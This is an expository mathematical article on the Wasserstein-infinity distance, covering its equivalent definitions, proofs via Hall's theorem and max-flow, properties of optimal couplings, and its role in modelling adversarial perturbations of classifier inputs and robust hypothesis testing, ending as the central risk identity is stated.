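# The Wasserstein-infinity distance as a model of input perturbations, and its link to robust hypothesis testing

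## Perturbation budgets, couplings and tests: the basic notions

The Wasserstein-infinity distance, written W∞, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the smallest distance r such that one distribution can be turned into the other without moving any positive amount of mass farther than r. In machine learning, it models adversarial perturbations, the small changes an attacker makes to a classifier's inputs to cause errors. It also links the study of these attacks to robust hypothesis testing, which seeks tests with guaranteed error rates when the distributions of the data are not known exactly.

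Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make an image-recognition network misclassify a picture by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they found by maximising the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The word "worst-case" matters for the mathematics because the attacker picks the change to suit the classifier, so results about random noise do not apply. The usual example, which *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also uses, is a photograph of a panda that a network labels as a wombat after a change no human viewer would notice. Researchers are still studying when such perturbations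 must exist, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Inputs, classes and classifiers

Most of the notation comes from Pydi and Jog's *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022). Inputs are points of a metric space X, a set with a distance d(x, x′) between any two points. For images, X could be the set of all lists of pixel values, and d either the Euclidean distance or the largest change in any single pixel. The general theorems require X to be complete and separable, as every Euclidean space is.

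Each input belongs to one of two classes, 0 or 1. Inputs of class 0 follow a distribution p₀, and inputs of class 1 follow p₁. The classes occur in the ratio T:1, so an input belongs to class 0 with probability T/(T+1) and to class 1 with probability 1/(T+1). Class 0 is at least as common as class 1, so T ≥ 1.

A classifier is then simply a set A, its decision region: points inside A get the label 1 and points outside get the label 0. Under 0-1 loss a wrong label costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, so the expected loss is the probability of error,

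T/(T+1) · p₀(A) + 1/(T+1) · p₁(Aᶜ),

where Aᶜ is the complement of A. The first term comes from class-0 inputs that land in A, the second from class-1 inputs that land outside it. This quantity is the standard risk, or clean error. Nothing in it refers to neural networks or to training. That is an advantage, since a lower limit on the error that holds for every (measurable) set A holds for every network too.

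### What the adversary may do

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) describes an adversary who receives a labelled example, replaces the input x with some x′ from an allowed neighbourhood of x, and passes x′ to the classifier, which has to recover the label. The adversary cannot interfere with training; tampering with training data is a different problem, called poisoning. In a metric space the natural neighbourhood is the closed ball of radius ε around x, so x′ must satisfy d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. The budget applies to each input separately, so leaving one input unchanged does not allow a larger change to another.

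The moved input keeps its label, and the class proportions stay at T:1. The adversary can change only the distribution of inputs within each class.

Keeping the label fixed under perturbation is a convention. If every point has a true label, given by some function c, one could instead judge the classifier's answer at x′ against c(x′). A classifier identical to c would then never make an error, whatever the budget. Under the fixed-label convention even c can fail, because a perturbation may move an input across a nearby class boundary. Pydi and Jog note that zero error under attack is possible only if the supports of p₀ and p₁, roughly the regions where each class occurs, lie at least 2ε apart. The fixed-label convention suits the panda example, because the image still shows a panda after the attack. It works poorly when ε is big enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, because a classifier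 that answers "8" is counted as wrong even though it has read the image correctly. Using any number from the theory therefore requires assuming that ε is small compared with the scale at which the true class changes.

The adversary can push an input into a decision region A exactly when some point of A is at most ε away. These inputs form the Minkowski expansion of A, written A⊕ε, which is the union of all closed balls of radius ε centred at points of A. For example, expanding a square in the plane adds a border of width ε with rounded corners.

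On the real line, the Minkowski expansion of A = (0, 1] is (−ε, 1+ε]. It includes 1+ε because that point is within ε of 1, which belongs to A. It excludes −ε because 0 is not in A, so every point of A is more than ε away from −ε, though by as little as one likes. The closed expansion, which contains all points whose distance to A is at most ε, is [−ε, 1+ε], and the open expansion, which requires a distance less than ε, is (−ε, 1+ε). For distributions with a density, the choice of expansion doesn't change any probability. It still matters for rigour, because the closed and open expansions always have a well-defined probability, while the Minkowski expansion of a Borel set (the usual kind of set to which a distribution assigns a probability) need not be a Borel set.

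The adversary can also push inputs out of A, and can do so exactly from the points in the expansion of A's complement. For example, if A = (0, 1] and ε is below one half, the adversary can push points in (0, ε] out to the left and points in (1−ε, 1] out to the right, so within A the label 1 is secure only on (ε, 1−ε].

### Moving one distribution onto another

Suppose the adversary follows a fixed rule f that sends each x to f(x). If the inputs followed a distribution μ before the move, they follow the push-forward f#μ afterwards, which gives a set B the probability

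f#μ(B) = μ(f⁻¹(B)),

the probability that μ gave to all the points that f sends into B. Write N(m, 1) for the normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. The rule f(x) = x + 0.5 pushes N(m, 1) forward to N(m + 0.5, 1).

Rules of this kind must send all the mass at one point to one place. No map can therefore turn a single point mass into two half-sized ones, and, as the *Lecture Notes* (2026) on convex optimisation point out, none can turn a distribution with an atom into one with a density. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) credits Leonid Kantorovich with the idea of letting mass split. A coupling of μ and ν is a joint distribution π of two random points, X and X′, such that X on its own follows μ and X′ on its own follows ν. For distributions on finitely many points, it is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the mass that travels from xᵢ to yⱼ, so the row sums give μ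 and the column sums give ν. A coupling always exists, since one can draw X and X′ independently. An adversary who can split mass can choose at random where to send x.

Two distributions usually have many couplings. For example, let μ put mass ½ on each of the points 0 and 1, and let ν put mass ½ on each of 1 and 2. One coupling shifts all the mass one step to the right. Another leaves the mass at 1 in place and moves the mass at 0 to 2.

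To say which is better one needs a price for distance. For a finite p ≥ 1, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

Wₚ(μ, ν) = the smallest value of (E[d(X, X′)ᵖ])^(1/p) over all couplings of μ and ν,

where E denotes the expectation. With p = 1 this is the average distance that the mass travels; a larger p gives more weight to long journeys. The two couplings compare as follows.

| Coupling | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 10 | Longest journey | Share of mass that moves |
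|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift all mass by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jump from 0 to 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.87 | 2 | ½ |

The two couplings give the same value at p = 1, and the shift gives the smaller value for every larger p. All other couplings of these two distributions are mixtures of these two, so Wₚ(μ, ν) = 1 for every p ≥ 1. When μ and ν are point masses at x and y, there is only one coupling, and Wₚ(μ, ν) = d(x, y). In this sense Wₚ extends the distance between points to a distance between distributions.

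As p grows, the p-th mean of d(X, X′) under each coupling approaches the essential supremum of d(X, X′), which is the smallest number that the distance exceeds with probability zero. For example, take a uniform random number U between 0 and 1, and change its value to 10 whenever U is exactly ½. The largest possible value is now 10, but the essential supremum is still 1 because the exception has probability zero. An event with probability one in a million would count in full. Replacing the p-th mean with the essential supremum in the definition of the Wasserstein distance gives the W∞ distance. The budget rule d(x, x′) ≤ ε is the same kind of condition, since it limits how far every input moves rather than the average.

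### Telling two distributions apart

A classifier for two classes is the same object as a statistical test between two hypotheses, "the input came from p₀" and "the input came from p₁". Statisticians call p₀(A), the probability of answering 1 when 0 is true, the type I error, and p₁(Aᶜ) the type II error. With equal priors (T = 1) the error is half their sum:

½[p₀(A) + p₁(Aᶜ)] = ½[1 − (p₁(A) − p₀(A))].

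To make this small one has to make p₁(A) − p₀(A) large. The largest value that the difference can take, over all sets A, is the total variation distance TV(p₀, p₁), and so the lowest error that any test can reach is

½(1 − TV(p₀, p₁)).

If the two distributions coincide, TV is 0 and no test does better than a coin toss. If they don't overlap, TV is 1 and some test is perfect. When p₀ and p₁ have densities, usually written with the same letters, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) shows that TV is one minus the area under the lower of the two density curves, so the lowest error is half that area.

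Total variation also has a transport interpretation, which Bhagoji and colleagues use. It is the lowest probability, over all couplings, that X and X′ differ, or equivalently the smallest share of the mass that must move to turn p₀ into p₁, however far it moves. The jump in the table above is the better coupling by this measure, because it moves ½ of the mass while the other coupling moves all of it. It is still the worse coupling for every Wₚ with p > 1. When an adversary has a perturbation budget, moves within the budget no longer count.

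Densities also show what the best test looks like. For a general prior ratio the error equals 1/(T+1) times

1 − ∫ₐ (p₁(x) − T·p₀(x)) dx, with the integral running over the region A.

The best A consists of the points where the integrand is positive, that is, where the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) exceeds T. Points where the ratio equals T can be included or left out. Often one would rather cap one type of error than weigh the two by priors, and the best test then has the same form. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test that answers 1 when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold η has the smallest type II error among all tests whose type I error is no larger than its own. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira, 2019) gives the classical version of the lemma.

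### An example with two normal distributions

Let p₀ = N(−1, 1) and p₁ = N(1, 1), with equal priors. Dividing one density by the other gives

p₁(x)/p₀(x) = exp(−(x−1)²/2 + (x+1)²/2) = exp(2x),

which exceeds 1 exactly when x is positive. The best classifier puts its threshold at 0, with A = [0, ∞). It errs on a class-0 input when a normal variable lands at least one standard deviation above its mean, which has probability 0.159, and by symmetry it errs equally often on class 1. The clean error is 0.159. This is the case without an adversary of a formula that Pydi and Jog (2019) derived in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* for any two normal distributions of equal variance. The total variation distance follows as 1 − 2 × 0.159, or about 0.683. Had class 0 been three times as common, the threshold would have moved to ½ ln 3, about 0.55.

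Shifting all of p₀ by 2 produces p₁. No coupling can move the mass a shorter distance on average, because the means are 2 apart, so the transport distance Wₚ(p₀, p₁) is 2 for every p. The coupling that attains the total variation instead leaves the shared 0.317 of the mass in place and moves only the rest, some of it a long way.

An adversary with a budget of ε = 0.5 can move each input by up to half a standard deviation, which is a quarter of the distance between the means. Class-0 inputs are at risk from −0.5 upwards, since the expansion of [0, ∞) is [−0.5, ∞), and class-1 inputs are at risk below 0.5. The adversary can put any input between −0.5 and 0.5 on either side of the threshold.

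By moving the points of class 0, an adversary with budget ε can turn its distribution p₀ into exactly those distributions within W∞ distance ε of p₀. For a given region A, the worst-case error on class 0 is the largest probability that any of these distributions gives to A, and the worst-case error on class 1 is defined likewise with the complement of A. Choosing A to keep both errors low is a testing problem in which each hypothesis is a set of distributions. The Neyman–Pearson lemma covers only tests of one distribution against another, and Kunisky and colleagues warn that optimal testing is more subtle beyond that case. Peter Huber and Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, for sets of a suitable kind, the problem reduces to testing between two distributions, the least favourable one from each set.

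## The W∞ distance and its equivalent definitions

Let μ and ν be distributions on a complete separable metric space. Pydi and Jog list three ways of defining the distance W∞(μ, ν):

- **Limit definition:** W∞(μ, ν) is the limit of Wₚ(μ, ν) as p grows without bound.
- **Coupling definition:** W∞(μ, ν) is the smallest value, over all couplings of μ and ν, of the essential supremum of d(X, X′).
- **Set definition:** W∞(μ, ν) is the infimum of the numbers δ > 0 for which μ(A) ≤ ν(A^δ) holds for every Borel set A.

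Here A^δ is the closed expansion of A with radius δ. The set definition uses no coupling, and it is the one that leads to capacities and robust tests, because it bounds the probability μ can give to each event.

*A class of Wasserstein metrics for probability distributions* (Givens and Shortt, 1984) treats W∞, in its coupling form, together with the finite orders. Its main result is an explicit formula for the p = 2 distance between normal distributions. The set definition rests on a theorem of Volker Strassen, later Huber's co-author. *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (Strassen, 1965) studies when a joint distribution exists that has two prescribed marginals and also meets further requirements, such as that all moves have length at most δ.

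### One case in all three forms

Let μ put mass ½ on each of the points 0 and 3, and let ν put mass ½ on each of 1 and 5. A coupling of μ and ν is determined by the mass t ∈ [0, ½] that it moves from 0 to 1. The remaining ½ − t at 0 goes to 5. The mass at 3 travels a distance of 2 for every t, because 1 and 5 are both at distance 2 from 3.

If t is below ½, some mass travels from 0 to 5, so the essential supremum is 5. If t = ½, half the mass travels 1 and half travels 2, so the essential supremum is 2. The coupling definition therefore gives W∞ = 2.

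For finite p, the expected p-th power of the distance is t + (½ − t)·5ᵖ + ½·2ᵖ, which is again smallest at t = ½. Hence

Wₚ(μ, ν) = (½(1 + 2ᵖ))^(1/p).

| p | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wₚ(μ, ν) | 1.5 | 1.58 | 1.87 | 1.99 |

For large p, the 1 is negligible beside 2ᵖ, so Wₚ is close to 2·(½)^(1/p). The factor ½ is the share of mass that moves the farthest. The p-th root of any positive share tends to 1, so the limit of Wₚ depends only on how far that mass moves, which is 2.

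For the set definition, we only need to check subsets of {0, 3}, because μ gives no mass to other points. The set {0} has μ-mass ½, so the inequality requires at least that much ν-mass within δ of 0, which means δ ≥ 1. For {3}, the inequality fails for every δ below 2, because both atoms of ν are exactly 2 away from 3 and ν({3}^δ) is therefore 0. At δ = 2 the inequality holds for {0}, {3} and {0, 3}, so the infimum is 2.

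### From couplings to sets

Suppose some coupling has d(X, X′) ≤ δ with probability 1. Whenever X lies in A, X′ lies in A^δ, and therefore

μ(A) = P(X ∈ A) ≤ P(X′ ∈ A^δ) = ν(A^δ).

So the set definition never gives a larger number than the coupling definition. If even one set violates the inequality, no coupling keeps all moves within δ. In the worked case, the set {3} violates it for every δ below 2, which rules out those values without a search through the couplings.

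The inequality looks lopsided, since it expands sets only on the side of ν. It nevertheless implies the same inequality with μ and ν exchanged. To see this, take any Borel set B and a number δ′ slightly larger than δ, and let A be the complement of B^δ′. Every point of A is more than δ′ away from B, so A^δ does not meet B. This gives

ν(B) ≤ 1 − ν(A^δ) ≤ 1 − μ(A) = μ(B^δ′).

As δ′ decreases to δ, the sets B^δ′ shrink to B^δ, and the inequality becomes ν(B) ≤ μ(B^δ). The argument first uses δ′ because a point of B may be at distance exactly δ from the complement of B^δ without being within reach of any slightly smaller expansion. For finite sets, one can take δ′ = δ from the start.

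Open expansions give the same infimum. The open δ-expansion of A is contained in A^δ, and A^δ is contained in every open expansion of A with a larger radius, so if the inequality holds with closed expansions at δ, it holds with open ones at every larger radius. The two versions can differ only at the infimum. For point masses at 0 and 1, for example, the closed version holds at δ = 1 but the open version fails.

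Chaining set inequalities proves the triangle inequality. If μ(A) ≤ ν(A^δ) and ν(B) ≤ ρ(B^ε) for all Borel sets A and B, then

μ(A) ≤ ν(A^δ) ≤ ρ((A^δ)^ε) ≤ ρ(A^(δ+ε)).

If W∞(μ, ν) = 0, letting δ go to 0 gives μ(F) ≤ ν(F) for every closed set F. By symmetry, μ(F) = ν(F) for every such F, so μ = ν. W∞ therefore has all the properties of a metric, except that it can be infinite.

### From sets to couplings: finitely many points

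The converse is harder to prove because each inequality constrains a single set, whereas a coupling has to satisfy all the constraints at once. *Couplings and Matchings* (Koperberg, 2024) shows that for finitely many points, the converse is equivalent to Hall's marriage theorem (1935). The theorem concerns two groups of n members each, where only some pairs across the groups are acceptable. Everyone can be paired off acceptably exactly when the members of every subset U of the first group together have at least as many acceptable partners as U has members.

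Suppose that all masses of μ and ν are multiples of 1/N. We replace each point of mass k/N by k copies, so that each distribution becomes a group of N copies, and call a pair of copies acceptable if their original points are at most δ apart. For any collection of copies from the first group, let U be the set of points they come from. The collection has at most N·μ(U) members and exactly N·ν(U^δ) acceptable partners, so the set inequality μ(U) ≤ ν(U^δ) is Hall's condition. Hall's theorem then gives a complete pairing of the two groups. Assigning mass 1/N to each pair gives a coupling that moves no mass farther than δ.

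For instance, let μ put mass ⅔ on 0 and ⅓ on 3, and let ν put mass ⅓ on each of −1, 1 and 2. With δ = 1, half of the mass at 0 can move to −1 and the other half to 1, while the mass at 3 moves to 2. If ν had its atoms at −1, 2 and 4 instead, no coupling could keep every move within distance 1, because μ gives the set {0} mass ⅔ and ν would put only ⅓ within distance 1 of it.

Masses such as 1/√2 do not divide into equal copies. Koperberg approximates them by fractions, allowing a small slack that shrinks to zero, and then takes a limit of the resulting couplings. Another route, which he also mentions, uses the max-flow min-cut theorem, a case of linear programming duality, and needs no approximation. Build a network in which a source sends μ(x) to each point x, an unlimited pipe joins x to y if d(x, y) ≤ δ, and each y drains at most ν(y) into a sink. A flow of total size 1 is a coupling within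 δ. The theorem equates the largest flow with the smallest total capacity of pipes whose removal separates source from sink. Cutting so that only the points of U stay connected to the source costs μ(Uᶜ) + ν(U^δ), so the largest flow is

1 − the largest value of μ(U) − ν(U^δ) over all sets U.

This equals 1 exactly when the set inequality holds for every U. In the worked case with δ = 1.9, U = {3} gives ½ − 0 = ½, and indeed only the half of the mass that goes from 0 to 1 can travel a distance of at most 1.9.

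Flows also make the distance computable. A set of 1,000 points has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, far too many to check, but a maximum flow can be computed efficiently. The list of acceptable pairs changes only when δ passes one of the distances between a point of μ and a point of ν, so W∞ must be one of those distances. With 1,000 points on each side, there are at most a million candidates, and binary search finds the right one with about 20 flow computations. *Polynomial-Time Solvers for the Discrete ∞-Optimal Transport Problems* (2023) is about faster methods for the same task.

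### From sets to couplings: general distributions

Strassen's original proof used functional analysis. Koperberg credits Richard Dudley with using Hall's theorem to prove an extended version in 1968.

Assume the set inequality at δ, and choose a small h > 0.

1. Cut the space into countably many pieces of diameter at most h. Separability makes this possible. Finitely many of the pieces hold all but a share h of each distribution, and the rest can be lumped together.
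2. Pick a representative point in each of the finitely many pieces and move the mass of the piece there. If the old inequality held at δ, the new one holds at δ + 3h, apart from an error of at most 2h caused by the lumped pieces.
3. Apply the finite theorem, in the version that tolerates a small error. It gives a coupling of the representatives in which all but a share 2h of the mass moves at most δ + 3h.
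4. Return to the original distributions. Draw a pair of pieces from this coupling, then draw X from μ within the first piece and X′ from ν within the second. The result couples μ and ν exactly, and all but a share 2h of the mass moves at most δ + 5h.

Now let h go to 0. Because the space is complete and separable, every single distribution on it is tight, meaning that for every κ > 0 some compact set K contains all but κ of its mass. If K does so for both μ and ν, then every coupling of them puts mass at least 1 − 2κ on K × K. The family of couplings is therefore tight, and by Prokhorov's theorem some sequence of the couplings from step 4 converges weakly to a coupling π of μ and ν (that is, the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges). For every r > 0, the pairs with d(x, x′) ≤ δ + r form a closed set. A closed set cannot lose probability in a weak limit, so π gives this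 set probability 1. Since r was arbitrary, π moves no mass farther than δ.

The equivalence can fail if the set of allowed pairs is not closed. Let μ be uniform on [0, 1] and ν uniform on [1, 2], and allow only moves strictly shorter than 1. The open 1-expansion of a set A inside [0, 1] covers [1, 1 + s), where s is the supremum of A, so its ν-mass is s, which is at least μ(A). The condition therefore holds for every set. But the means of the two distributions differ by 1, so no coupling can have all its moves shorter than 1.

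The best-known form of Strassen's theorem concerns couplings in which X never exceeds X′ in some ordering. In *Coupling Theory, Optimal Transport, and Strassen’s Theorem Beyond Regular Orders*, Jaffe and Raban (2025) found that for orderings without the usual topological regularity, the theorem "nearly holds" but the full statement has counterexamples. This problem does not arise for the W∞ version, because the relation d(x, x′) ≤ δ is closed for any metric.

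### The limit of Wₚ, and why a best coupling exists

We now relate Wₚ for finite p to the coupling definition of W∞. For any coupling, the p-th mean of the distance increases with p and never exceeds the essential supremum, so Wₚ also increases with p and is at most W∞. We write L for the limit of Wₚ as p → ∞ and assume L is finite.

For each p, let γₚ be a coupling that attains Wₚ. By the tightness argument above, some sequence of these converges weakly to a coupling γ as p grows. For any q < p, the q-th mean of the distance under γₚ is at most its p-th mean, which is Wₚ and so at most L. The q-th mean cannot rise in the weak limit, so it is also at most L under γ. Letting q grow then shows that the essential supremum of the distance under γ is at most L, and hence W∞ ≤ L. Since W∞ is never smaller than L, the two are equal, and if L is infinite, so is W∞.

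The argument also produces a coupling that attains the minimum. Brizzi, De Pascale and Kausamo (2023), in *L^∞-Optimal Transport for a Class of Strictly Quasiconvex Cost Functions*, state more generally that such a coupling exists for any lower semicontinuous cost, meaning one whose value at a point never exceeds the limit of its values along a sequence approaching that point. It exists because the set of couplings is compact and the largest cost cannot jump up in a limit.

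Because an optimal coupling exists, W∞(μ, ν) ≤ ε holds exactly when some coupling keeps every move within ε, almost surely. Otherwise, an adversary with budget ε might be unable to reach a distribution at distance exactly ε, even though any larger budget would suffice.

### Distributions on the real line

On the line there is a formula. Write F_μ⁻¹(u) for the u-quantile of μ, the smallest x with μ((−∞, x]) ≥ u. Then

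W∞(μ, ν) = the supremum of |F_μ⁻¹(u) − F_ν⁻¹(u)| over all u between 0 and 1.

Let u be uniform between 0 and 1, and let X and X′ be the u-quantiles of μ and ν. This coupling shows that W∞ is at most the supremum over u of the gap between the two quantiles. For the opposite bound, suppose that at some u the quantile b of ν exceeds the quantile a of μ by more than δ. The half-line A = (−∞, a] has μ-mass at least u, but its expansion (−∞, a + δ] ends before b and so has ν-mass less than u, which violates the set inequality. If the quantile of μ is the larger one, the same argument works with the two distributions exchanged. On the line, it is therefore enough to check the set inequality for half-lines, with μ and ν in either order.

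In the worked example, the two quantile functions equal 0 and 1 for u ≤ ½, and 3 and 5 for u > ½. The differences are 1 and 2, so the formula again gives the larger, 2.

Shifting a distribution moves all its quantiles by the same distance, but changing its spread does not. Every quantile of N(0, 4), which has standard deviation 2, is twice the corresponding quantile of N(0, 1). The difference is 1.96 at u = 0.975 and 3.09 at u = 0.999, and it grows without bound as u approaches 1. So W∞ between these two distributions is infinite, although W₂ is 1. An adversary with a finite budget therefore cannot turn one into the other. Pixel values lie in a bounded range, so W∞ is always finite for images.

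### A small share of mass that travels far

The Lévy–Prokhorov distance, an older and better-known measure, has almost the same set definition. It is the infimum of the numbers ε > 0 such that

μ(A) ≤ ν(A^ε) + ε for every Borel set A.

Strassen derived an equivalent description in terms of couplings: the distance is the smallest ε for which some coupling moves at most a share ε of the mass farther than ε. Removing the extra ε from the inequality removes the exempt share from the coupling, and what remains is W∞. (One can also fix the permitted distance and ask how much mass must exceed it, which is the question behind the lowest achievable adversarial risk.)

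Let μ be the point mass at 0, and let ν leave 1 − η of the mass at 0 and put the share η at a distant point M. There is only one coupling, and it moves a share η over the distance M. So W∞ = M for every positive η, and Wₚ = η^(1/p)·M. For the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, an ε below M leaves the set {0} short by η, so ε must be at least η, and the distance is the smaller of η and M. With η = 0.001 and M = 100 the values are:

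| Distance | Value |
|---|---|
| Lévy–Prokhorov | 0.001 |
| W₁ | 0.1 |
| W₂ | 3.16 |
| W₁₀ | 50.1 |
| W∞ | 100 |

If the data are images, ν replaces one image in a thousand with something entirely different. ν is still very close to the original distribution in Lévy–Prokhorov distance, but an adversary who has to keep every change imperceptible could not have produced it. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance also compares a length with a probability, so it may not scale in proportion when the unit of length changes. W∞ is a length, so doubling all distances doubles it.

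If M stays fixed and η goes to 0, then ν approaches μ in the Lévy–Prokhorov distance and in every Wₚ of finite order, but W∞ stays at M. *Stability of invariant measures* (2008), which arrives at W∞ through the study of dynamical systems, proves that the metric is not topologically equivalent to any Wₚ with finite p. The difference matters for sampling. Suppose we toss a fair coin 1,001 times, recording 0 for tails and 1 for heads. The sample cannot split evenly, so some mass has to move between 0 and 1 to match the true distribution. W∞ between the sample and the true distribution is thus always 1, while W₁ is typically around 0.01. A guarantee over all distributions within a small W∞ distance of the sample therefore need not cover the distribution that generated it.

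In other fields this strictness is an advantage. *Gradient Existence and Energy Finiteness of Local Minimizers* (2026) uses W∞ to define which arrangements of matter are neighbours in the search for local minimisers of a binary star's energy. Under a finite-order Wasserstein distance, an arrangement with a tiny amount of matter very far away could still be a neighbour.

### Minimising a maximum

Champion, De Pascale and Juutinen (2008), in *The ∞-Wasserstein distance*, were the first to study the minimisation behind W∞ as a transport problem in its own right. In ordinary optimal transport, the total cost of a mixture of two couplings is the weighted average of their costs. Under W∞, the longest move in a mixture is the longer of the two couplings' longest moves. In the worked case, mixing the couplings with values 2 and 5 in equal parts gives 5, whereas a convex cost would give at most 3.5.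 W∞ does have a weaker property than convexity, because if two couplings both keep all moves within δ, so does every mixture of them. *A Study of the Dual Problem of the One-Dimensional L^∞-Optimal Transport Problem* (De Pascale and Louet, 2017) calls this level-convexity.

There are usually many optimal couplings as well. De Pascale, Kausamo and Wyczesany (2023), in *60 years of cyclic monotonicity*, give an example in which μ spreads half its mass evenly over [0, 1] and puts the other half at 1, while ν spreads half evenly over [0, 1] and puts the other half at 10. The mass at 10 has to come from [0, 1], and the nearest source is the atom at 1, so W∞ is 9. Any coupling of the two uniform halves is then optimal, because it moves no point by more than 1. For example, that mass can stay in place or be flipped by sending x to 1 − x.

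To rule out such pointless moves, Champion and colleagues introduced infinite cyclical monotonicity. A coupling has this property if it is concentrated on a set of pairs such that, for any finite selection (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ) from the set, no reassignment of the yᵢ among the xᵢ reduces the largest distance between paired points. The coupling that leaves every point of the interval in place has this property, but the flip does not, because it sends 0.1 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 0.1, and exchanging these destinations reduces the largest distance from 0.8 to 0.

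Champion and colleagues proved that, for the Euclidean distance on compact sets, the couplings with this property are exactly the restrictable ones, meaning that every part of the coupling is optimal between its own marginals. *The L^∞ optimal transport* (Jylhä, 2015) extended the theory to complete separable spaces and more general continuous costs. Brizzi and colleagues note that when all the Wₚ are finite, the limit γ of the Wₚ-optimal couplings in the existence proof also has this property.

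On the line, a coupling is optimal if no exchange of two destinations shortens the longer of the two moves. If x₁ < x₂ are sent to y₁ > y₂, exchanging their destinations always shortens the longer move, and only the quantile coupling never reverses the order of two points in this way. In the plane, checking pairs is not enough. Brizzi and colleagues take the uniform distribution on a circle as both μ and ν, and rotate every point by less than a quarter turn. No exchange between two points helps, yet the rotation is not optimal, because the identity moves nothing. With a rotation of 30 degrees, for example, each of twelve equally spaced points moves to its neighbour's place, and reassigning all twelve destinations lets every point stay put.

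The cost must also be continuous. De Pascale and colleagues give a counterexample in which the cost is 1 for staying in place and 2 for any move, and the map shifts the points of [0, 1] by an irrational amount, wrapping around at the end. For any finite set of points, the starting points and destinations never form a closed cycle, so no reassignment brings all the costs down to 1. The shift is therefore infinitely cyclically monotone, but it is not optimal, because the identity has a maximum cost of 1 instead of 2. This cannot happen for W∞, since its cost is a metric and metrics are continuous.

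Ordinary transport problems have a dual problem, whose solutions, the Kantorovich potentials, reveal the optimal couplings. A dual for W∞ came only in 2017, from Barron, Bocea and Jensen. In the form that De Pascale and Louet give for compactly supported distributions, W∞ is the smallest λ for which

∫ φ dμ + ∫ ψ dν ≤ 0

holds for all integrable functions φ and ψ such that φ(x) + ψ(y) ≤ 0 whenever |x − y| ≤ λ. The set inequality is a special case. Let φ be 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, and let ψ be −1 on A^λ and 0 elsewhere. The constraint holds, and the sum of the integrals is μ(A) − ν(A^λ). Strassen's theorem means that these simple functions already detect every failure.

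At λ = W∞ the functions φ = ψ = 0 always solve the dual problem, but they carry no information. For distributions on the line without atoms, De Pascale and Louet constructed a more informative solution, in which φ varies around exactly the points that the monotone coupling moves the full distance W∞. They used it to prove that all optimal couplings move a common set of points the full distance and agree with the monotone coupling on the points moved that far, though they can differ elsewhere. The problem in higher dimensions still has no comparable substitute for Kantorovich potentials. De Pascale and Pegon (2026) construct potentials for a related class of maps in *A Rockafellar theorem for cyclically quasi-monotone maps*, which they present as a step towards one.

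## The adversary who moves points and the adversary who moves distributions

One attacker changes each panda picture it receives by at most ε. Another, described by the W∞ ball, replaces the whole distribution of panda pictures with one at distance at most ε. Against a fixed classifier, both attackers can cause the same maximum expected loss, provided the loss function is regular enough for the expectations to exist.

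### Four ways to describe the adversary

Since labels and class proportions stay fixed, the total risk is a weighted sum of each class's worst case, so we can treat one class at a time. Let μ be the distribution of inputs in one class, and let φ(x) ≥ 0 be the loss that a fixed classifier incurs when an input from that class appears at x. For class 0 under 0-1 loss, φ equals 1 on the decision region A and 0 elsewhere.

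The most common description takes the worst point near each input. Write

φ^ε(x) = the supremum of φ(x′) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

for the worst loss within reach of x. Averaging it over the inputs gives the supremum risk,

R_sup = E_μ[φ^ε(X)].

This formula gives the result of a perfect attack at each point but doesn't specify an attack strategy. To make the strategy explicit, let the adversary choose a measurable map f with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε for every x. The map risk R_map is the supremum of E_μ[φ(f(X))] over all such maps.

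An adversary who also randomises uses a Markov kernel, which assigns to each x a distribution κₓ. The adversary draws the new input x′ from κₓ. Under the budget, x′ must lie within ε of x with probability 1. R_ker is the supremum of the expected loss over all such kernels. Pydi and Jog (2019) used kernels to define an adversary who perturbs data, partly because real attackers may randomise and partly because φ^ε can fail to be measurable.

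The fourth description does not refer to individual inputs. R_ball, the distributionally robust risk for the W∞ ball, is the supremum of E_μ′[φ] over all distributions μ′ with W∞(μ, μ′) ≤ ε.

These four numbers satisfy

R_map ≤ R_ker ≤ R_ball ≤ R_sup.

The first inequality holds because a map is a deterministic kernel. The second holds because a kernel produces a coupling of X and X′ in which no point moves more than ε, so the distribution of X′ lies in the W∞ ball. The third is half of the identity proved below.

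Maps reach fewer distributions than kernels do because they cannot split an atom, but the extra distributions do not increase the worst-case risk. Let μ be the point mass at 0 on the real line, and let the budget be 1. A map can send the mass to any single point of [−1, 1], while the W∞ ball around μ contains every distribution on that interval. The expected loss under any such distribution is an average of values of the loss φ on [−1, 1], so it cannot exceed the supremum of φ there. Randomising could help the adversary only if the classifier has not yet been chosen.

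Kernels, by contrast, can produce every distribution in the ball. If W∞(μ, μ′) ≤ ε, some coupling of X and X′ keeps every move within ε. This coupling splits into the distribution μ of X and the conditional distribution of X′ given X = x. On a complete separable space, these conditional distributions form a kernel that turns μ into μ′. Pydi and Jog proved R_ker = R_ball in this way for separable Hilbert spaces. They also noted that the two adversaries differ formally. In their model, the adversary who perturbs distributions draws x′ knowing only the label, so x′ is independent of the original x given the label, while a kernel keeps x′ close to x. The risk is the same because the loss depends only on x′ and the label.

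### The central identity

The identity that makes all four descriptions agree is

the supremum of E_μ′[φ] over all μ′ with W∞(μ, μ′) ≤ ε = E_μ[φ^ε(X)].

The left side is R_ball and the right side is R_sup.

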